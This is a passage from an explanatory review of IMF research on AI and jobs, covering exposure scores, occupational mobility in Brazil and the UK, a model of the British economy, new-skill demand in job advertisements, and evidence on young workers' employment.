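O*NET describes American jobs, and the note assumes an accountant in Kenya does the same tasks as one in Ohio. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development*, a 2025 working paper from a Polish research institute, tested this assumption and found that differences in tasks within the same occupation explain about 47 percent of the variation in exposure between countries. The main reason is that workers in poorer countries use computers less. A later version, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages*, covers about 89 percent of global employment.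 It puts exposure in low-income countries roughly 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries, again largely because of the tasks within each job.

The note's figure of 26 percent for low-income countries is therefore probably too high, and the true gap between rich and poor countries is wider. The Polish research also found that exposure had been rising in rich countries because the tasks within jobs were changing, whereas the 2024 note holds those tasks fixed. The note acknowledges both assumptions and describes its results as more relevant to the short and medium term.

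Poor countries with low exposure can still lose out, because a country that cannot use AI also misses its benefits. Cazzaniga and colleagues built an AI preparedness index from indicators of digital infrastructure, skills and labor policy, innovation, and regulation. Richer countries generally scored higher. The note recommends that poorer countries start with internet access and digital skills, and that richer ones put more weight on innovation and regulation. It recommends safety nets and retraining for both. The IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies* (2025) gave similar advice on education to Asia's emerging economies, which have relatively few jobs that AI would complement.

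### Moving between jobs in Brazil and the UK

A clerk whose job disappears may be fine if she can become a manager. To measure how often workers change occupations, the economists used surveys from Brazil and the UK that cover the same households for five quarters in a row. In an average year, about 44 percent of college-educated workers in Brazil and 30 percent in the UK changed occupation, compared with 38 and 27 percent of other workers.

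These rates may be too high, at least for Brazil. The Brazilian survey does not identify individuals from one quarter to the next, so the researchers matched people by their characteristics, and a wrong match can look like a change of occupation.

Among college-educated workers who left low-complementarity jobs, more than a third moved to high-complementarity ones. Workers without a degree made this move less often. In *Gen-AI*, her slides for the March seminar, Jaumotte (2024) stated the British result more strongly, writing that a third of graduates in "at risk" jobs were able to make the transition. The figure covers only people who changed occupation, who are a minority. If graduates in these jobs switch at the average British rate, only about one in ten makes the move in a given year. Four of the note's authors developed this analysis in a separate paper, Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues'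 *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* (2024).

Graduates typically make the move in their twenties and thirties. The note warns that if young people learn the business in clerical and other junior posts before rising to jobs with more responsibility, AI could eliminate the posts where they start. These losses would not show up as layoffs, because firms would never have hired the people affected. But AI may also help beginners learn faster. The note cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of the least experienced workers most and made little difference to experts.

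In both countries, people aged 55 and over who lost a job were less likely than younger people to be working again a year later. Those who had held high-complementarity jobs were also less likely than workers aged 35 to 55 to find another. Part of the reason is that training pays off over fewer years for someone close to retirement, so workers and employers have less reason to invest in it. Older people may also be unwilling to move house, and some employers may prefer younger applicants.

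All this evidence comes from years before AI was displacing many workers. A clerk who chose to leave for a better job in 2018 had an easier time than one looking for work alongside thousands of other clerks.

### A model of the British economy

Exposure scores cannot show what happens to incomes, so the note also uses a model by Emma Rockall, Pizzinelli and Tavares. It represents the British economy as a large set of tasks that either people or capital can perform, with households that differ in skills and wealth. In the model, AI affects households in three ways. It takes over some tasks, which moves income from workers to owners of capital. It shifts demand toward workers in high-complementarity jobs and away from others. It can also make workers more productive, which raises demand for labor in general.

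The economists assumed that the labor share would fall by 5.5 percentage points, as it had in the UK between 1980 and 2014, instead of estimating how many tasks AI would take over. They noted that trade, weaker unions and higher profit margins had contributed to the earlier fall, which is consistent with Jaumotte's research on unions and inequality. The assumption therefore treats the effect of AI as equal to the combined effect of all those forces.

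They ran three scenarios with the same fall in the labor share:

| Scenario | Output | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Low complementarity | Up almost 10% | Pay gap narrows, but top earners still gain through capital |
| High complementarity | Up about as much | Low earners lose 2%, top earners gain almost 8% |
| High complementarity and high productivity | Up 16% | Low earners gain 2%, top earners gain almost 14% |

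In the low-complementarity scenario, the pay gap narrows because well-paid workers are the most exposed and lose the most tasks. With high complementarity, stronger demand for their remaining work makes up much of that loss. The model assumes that complementarity leaves the total share of income going to workers unchanged, so lawyers' gains from it come at the expense of clerks and others. Only the productivity boost in the last scenario leaves everyone better off, though the gains are very uneven. A low earner with £15,000 a year would gain about £300, and a top earner with £100,000 almost £14,000.

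Some of these results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Wealth inequality rises in every scenario because the labor share always falls and rich households own most of the capital. The economists assumed in the last scenario that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to workers' productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 16 percent. Because the amount of labor in the model is fixed, this assumption largely accounts for the 16 percent rise in output.

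The more informative result is how the gains divide between rich and poor, and how much that division depends on complementarity, which nobody can yet measure directly. The model compares the economy before AI with the economy after it has fully adjusted, so it provides little information about the years in between, when people may be out of work. It also assumes that taxes and benefits stay the same, although a government could use them to share the gains more widely.

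### How Georgieva used the figures

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, drew wide attention to the exposure figures when she announced them in a blog post on the day the note came out, just before the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos. She wrote that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit from AI, while in the other half it might reduce hiring and pay, and in extreme cases eliminate the job.

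IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva later summarized the findings more briefly and in stronger terms. In Zurich in May 2024, she compared AI to a tsunami hitting the labor market and said it was likely to affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent worldwide within two years. The note gives no such timeframe and describes the pace of adoption as difficult to foresee. At Davos in January 2026, she again compared AI to a tsunami and repeated both percentages, this time as the share of jobs that AI would enhance, eliminate or transform in the coming years.

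Georgieva thus turned a ranking of occupations into a forecast. The note used an index from 2021 to measure where AI could be used, and did not estimate how many of those jobs would change or when. The forecast may prove right, or even too low, but the 40 and 60 percent figures are not evidence for it. They were also the authors' figures and not the IMF's, which is easy to forget now that Georgieva has adopted them.

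## Job advertisements and the 2026 study of new skills

The 2024 study scored how AI might affect each occupation. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, by Jaumotte, Kim and six others (January 2026), used millions of online job advertisements to track employers' demand for skills that had hardly appeared in the labor market fifteen years earlier. Demand for new skills in general was associated with higher pay and more jobs, while demand for AI skills was associated with higher advertised pay but fewer jobs in some occupations.

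This Staff Discussion Note also lists its eight authors alphabetically, so Jaumotte's name coming first does not mean she led the work. Four of them (Jaumotte, Longji Li, Giovanni Melina and Marina Tavares) had also worked on the 2024 note.

### What counts as a new skill

The advertisements come from Lightcast, a company that collects them from more than 220,000 websites, removes duplicates and extracts the skills each one mentions. Its list has more than 30,000 skills. The study covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Denmark, Brazil and South Africa. The American data go back to 2010, but those for Denmark, Brazil and South Africa cover only a few recent years.

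The economists counted a skill as new if less than 1 percent of the US job advertisements that mentioned it from 2010 to 2024 dated from 2010–11, after adjusting for the growing number of advertisements. Power BI and Tableau, two programs for displaying data, count as new skills under this definition, but the programming language Python does not.

The test shows when a term spread through job advertisements, not when the skill was invented. Milling cutters and industrial dishwashers were among the fastest-growing new skills in Germany in 2024, though factories and canteens have used them for decades. Such entries probably reflect changes in how employers write advertisements or how Lightcast labels them.

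About 1 in 10 advertisements in the advanced economies lists at least one new skill, against about 1 in 20 in Brazil and South Africa. More than half of the new skills are in information technology, and others include telecare and social media management. AI skills appeared in fewer than 1 percent of US advertisements before 2015 and in almost 5 percent in the first half of 2025. In 2024, about half of the advertisements for AI skills listed only the ability to use tools such as ChatGPT, a quarter listed only the skills to build AI systems, and a quarter listed both.

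Online advertisements overrepresent professional and technical jobs, especially in emerging economies, where many people farm or work informally. The economists therefore reweighted the Brazilian and South African figures by the number of people who work in each occupation. This lowered the share of advertisements with new skills by about 3 percentage points in Brazil and 10 in South Africa. They did not reweight the figures for advanced economies, which would have fallen by about 2 points. If both groups were reweighted, the share would be about 8 percent in advanced economies and 5 percent in emerging economies, rather than 10 and 5.

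Reweighting also can't add informal work to the data. A mechanic at a large garage and one who works at the roadside have the same occupation, but only the garage is likely to advertise online. In richer countries, the gap comes from companies that may need new skills without advertising for them, because they train and promote their own staff.

### Pay and jobs in local labor markets

The economists compared the pay offered in 54.3 million American and 5.6 million British job advertisements from 2020 to 2024, comparing only those for the same occupation, industry, county and year that listed the same number of skills. Pay was about 3 to 3.4 percent higher in advertisements that listed a new skill. In those that listed four or more new skills, it was 8.5 percent higher in the United States and 15.1 percent higher in the United Kingdom.

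The comparison does not control for the employer, so part of the premium may come from better-paying companies adopting new tools first. Jaumotte and colleagues found that among listed American companies, the larger and more productive ones asked for new skills more often.

A premium for people with the skill says little about everyone else, so the economists also compared commuting zones, areas of the United States within which most people both live and work. They related the change in each zone's wages and employment between 2013 and 2023 to the growth in its demand for new skills. Because a local boom could raise all three, they used instrumental variables again, this time to predict each zone's demand from its older mix of jobs:

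Z_c = Σ_o w_co s_o

Here w_co is the share of workers in zone c who had occupation o in 2000, and s_o is the share of 2013 advertisements for that occupation that asked for new skills in an early-adopting place, either California or the United Kingdom. For example, if 30 percent of advertisements for software developers and 5 percent of those for cashiers asked for a new skill, a zone with 20 percent developers and 80 percent cashiers would score 10. A zone with 5 percent developers and 95 percent cashiers would score 6.25.

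A 1 percentage point rise in the share of advertisements with new skills raised average hourly wages by 2.3 percent and employment by 1.3 percent. The share rose by 3.3 points over the decade, which implies gains of about 7.6 percent in wages and 4.3 percent in employment. The estimated effect on population was 5.3 percent, larger than the effect on employment, so many of the additional workers may have moved in from elsewhere. In that case, the gain for the whole country would be smaller.

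Managers, engineers and other highly skilled workers gained the most. Low-skilled workers gained too, probably because better-paid neighbors spent more on local services. The effects on clerical workers and on factory and other blue-collar workers were small and statistically insignificant. The economists warn that this pattern could shrink the middle class.

The method assumes that a zone's mix of jobs in 2000 affected later growth only through new skills. But zones with many professionals may have prospered for other reasons, such as the growth of finance or the appeal of large cities. The regressions control for education and industry, which removes some of this problem. The economists also report that their two instruments passed a test of validity, but that test mainly checks whether the instruments produce similar estimates. Because both use the same local job mix, their estimates could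 be similar and still share the same bias.

The German results are weaker. Across 96 regions between 2019 and 2023, a 1-point rise in demand for new skills raised wages by 0.9 percent and had no clear effect on employment. The period is short and includes the pandemic. In regions with few union members, new skills were associated with higher wages but lower employment. Where membership was somewhat higher, the effect on employment was significantly better, which suggests that unions protected jobs, perhaps in exchange for smaller pay rises. However, the membership figures date from the early 1990s, so they are a rough guide to union strength three decades later. In the United States, new skills spread less in areas with more union members.

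### AI skills and employment

In the United Kingdom, advertisements for AI skills offered about 7.5 to 8 percent more pay, whether the job involved building AI or using it. In the United States, the premium was above 8 percent for building AI but only about 2 percent for using it, slightly less than for new skills unrelated to AI.

To estimate how AI skills affected employment, Jaumotte and colleagues compared the change in employment in American commuting zones after AI skills arrived with the change over the same years in zones that AI skills had not yet reached. They did this separately for the three groups of occupations from the 2024 note.

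The clearest losses were in highly exposed occupations with low complementarity, where AI is more likely to replace workers than to assist them. Five years after AI skills arrived in a zone, employment in these occupations was 6.3 percent lower than in other zones for each additional percentage point of demand for those skills. Demand rose by an average of 0.57 percentage points, which gives the note's headline figure of 3.6 percent lower employment. Exposed occupations with high complementarity showed no significant change. AI skills did not raise overall employment, whereas other new skills did.

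The 3.6 percent figure is a difference in employment between places and does not necessarily mean that employment fell. If these jobs grew by 10 percent in zones with little demand for AI skills and by 6 percent in zones with more, employment in the second group would be 3.6 percent lower than if it had grown at the first group's rate, even though it rose. The figure also cannot be used to calculate a national total, because work may have moved from one zone to another.

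The comparison is evidence of cause only if the zones would have developed alike without AI skills. The economists checked whether employment was already diverging in the three years before the skills arrived, but that check can't rule out a later shock that hit the same places. After 2019, the pandemic and the spread of remote work both affected technology centers differently from other areas. Employment in occupations with low exposure was also 4 to 5 percent lower one and three years after AI skills arrived, which fits poorly with AI as the only cause. The economists suggest that job losses elsewhere in the zone reduced demand for these workers, but a general local slowdown would produce much the same result.

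The employment data end in 2023, so the five-year result can come only from places where AI skills had arrived by 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The result is evidence about the effects of machine learning from that period, and generative AI may have larger or smaller effects.

A separate analysis in the note uses vacancies from 2019 to 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first year. Where more firms had adopted AI by 2019, vacancies in low-complementarity occupations grew more slowly than those in high-complementarity ones. The difference was about 2.5 percent for an adoption gap like that between Boston and Portland, Oregon. But this measure of adoption also predates generative AI.

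The IMF's managing director, not Jaumotte, wrote its blog post on the study, *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (Georgieva 2026). Georgieva kept the 3.6 percent figure as a comparison between regions, but presented it alongside evidence that generative AI reduces entry-level hiring, so readers could easily assume that both findings concern the same technology. Jaumotte commented on *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, an IMF note of April 2026 that drew on a scenario-planning workshop. The note's acknowledgments include thanks to her but not her views.

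### Young workers in 2026

Jaumotte and her colleagues repeated the 2024 note's warning that AI poses particular problems for young people. They estimated job losses by occupation, not by age group, and based the warning on the large share of young people in low-complementarity jobs and on outside research, including the first version of a Stanford study that has since been updated.

The new version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Payrolls count people who have jobs, whereas generative AI may lead employers to post advertisements they have little intention of filling. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the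 exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The IMF note cited the 13 percent decline reported in the first version. That figure is not directly comparable with the later one because it was adjusted for changes at each firm. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened to 19 percent.

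The Stanford results support the distinction between replacing and assisting workers. The IMF economists inferred this distinction from the nature of each job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people used Anthropic's model Claude. Brynjolfsson's team found the declines mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complemented workers. Employers had cut back on hiring more than they had laid people off.

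The Stanford economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of it emerged before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller one. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they wrote that no single study, including their own, should count as definitive.

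French evidence shows a similar change in hiring. In an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily perform or assist with tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. A count of all jobs would therefore miss this change, which matters to people looking for a first permanent job. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concluded in June 2026 that research could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

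Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. A weak job market can reduce youth hiring on its own. But it would explain why AI-exposed jobs did worse in the American and French data only if those jobs were also more sensitive to the slowdown.

### The Skill Imbalance Index and policy advice

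Jaumotte and colleagues also asked whether countries are training enough people for the new skills. Their Skill Imbalance Index compares a country's likely demand, D, with its likely supply, S, each as a ratio to the American level:

I_c = (D_c / D_US − S_c / S_US) / M

M is the largest absolute gap for any country, which keeps the index between −1 and 1. Demand depends on how many people work in each occupation, and supply on how many graduates each field of study produces. The economists assumed that each occupation needs new skills, and each field provides them, at the same rate as in the United States. The index is therefore a projection from a country's jobs and degrees and does not count unfilled posts.

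Sweden has many professional and technical jobs but relatively few graduates likely to have the new skills, so its index is strongly positive. The economists advise countries in this position to expand worker training, strengthen science and engineering education and teach information technology in every field of study. Ireland has the largest supply of such graduates among the 36 countries, and its index is negative. For countries like Ireland, the economists recommend helping companies use the skills through incentives for innovation, easier business creation and better access to finance.

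A high score can also come from low supply alone. Brazil is near the bottom for projected demand, but it produces so few graduates with new skills that the economists group it with Sweden. Unlike Sweden, Brazil also has to create more jobs that use these skills. Luxembourg has the highest score partly because the index counts only domestic graduates, while the country relies heavily on foreign-born workers.

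For all countries, the economists recommend retraining, apprenticeships, and affordable housing so that people can move to where the jobs are. They also recommend limits on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from taking their skills to a rival. In parts of the United States with stricter agreements, new skills raised wages less.

American areas with more generous unemployment benefits gained fewer jobs from new skills, but the economists still recommend stronger unemployment insurance for people who need longer to find new work. They would combine it with effective retraining. Jaumotte, Blanchard and Loungani had similarly discussed protecting workers rather than particular jobs in 2013.
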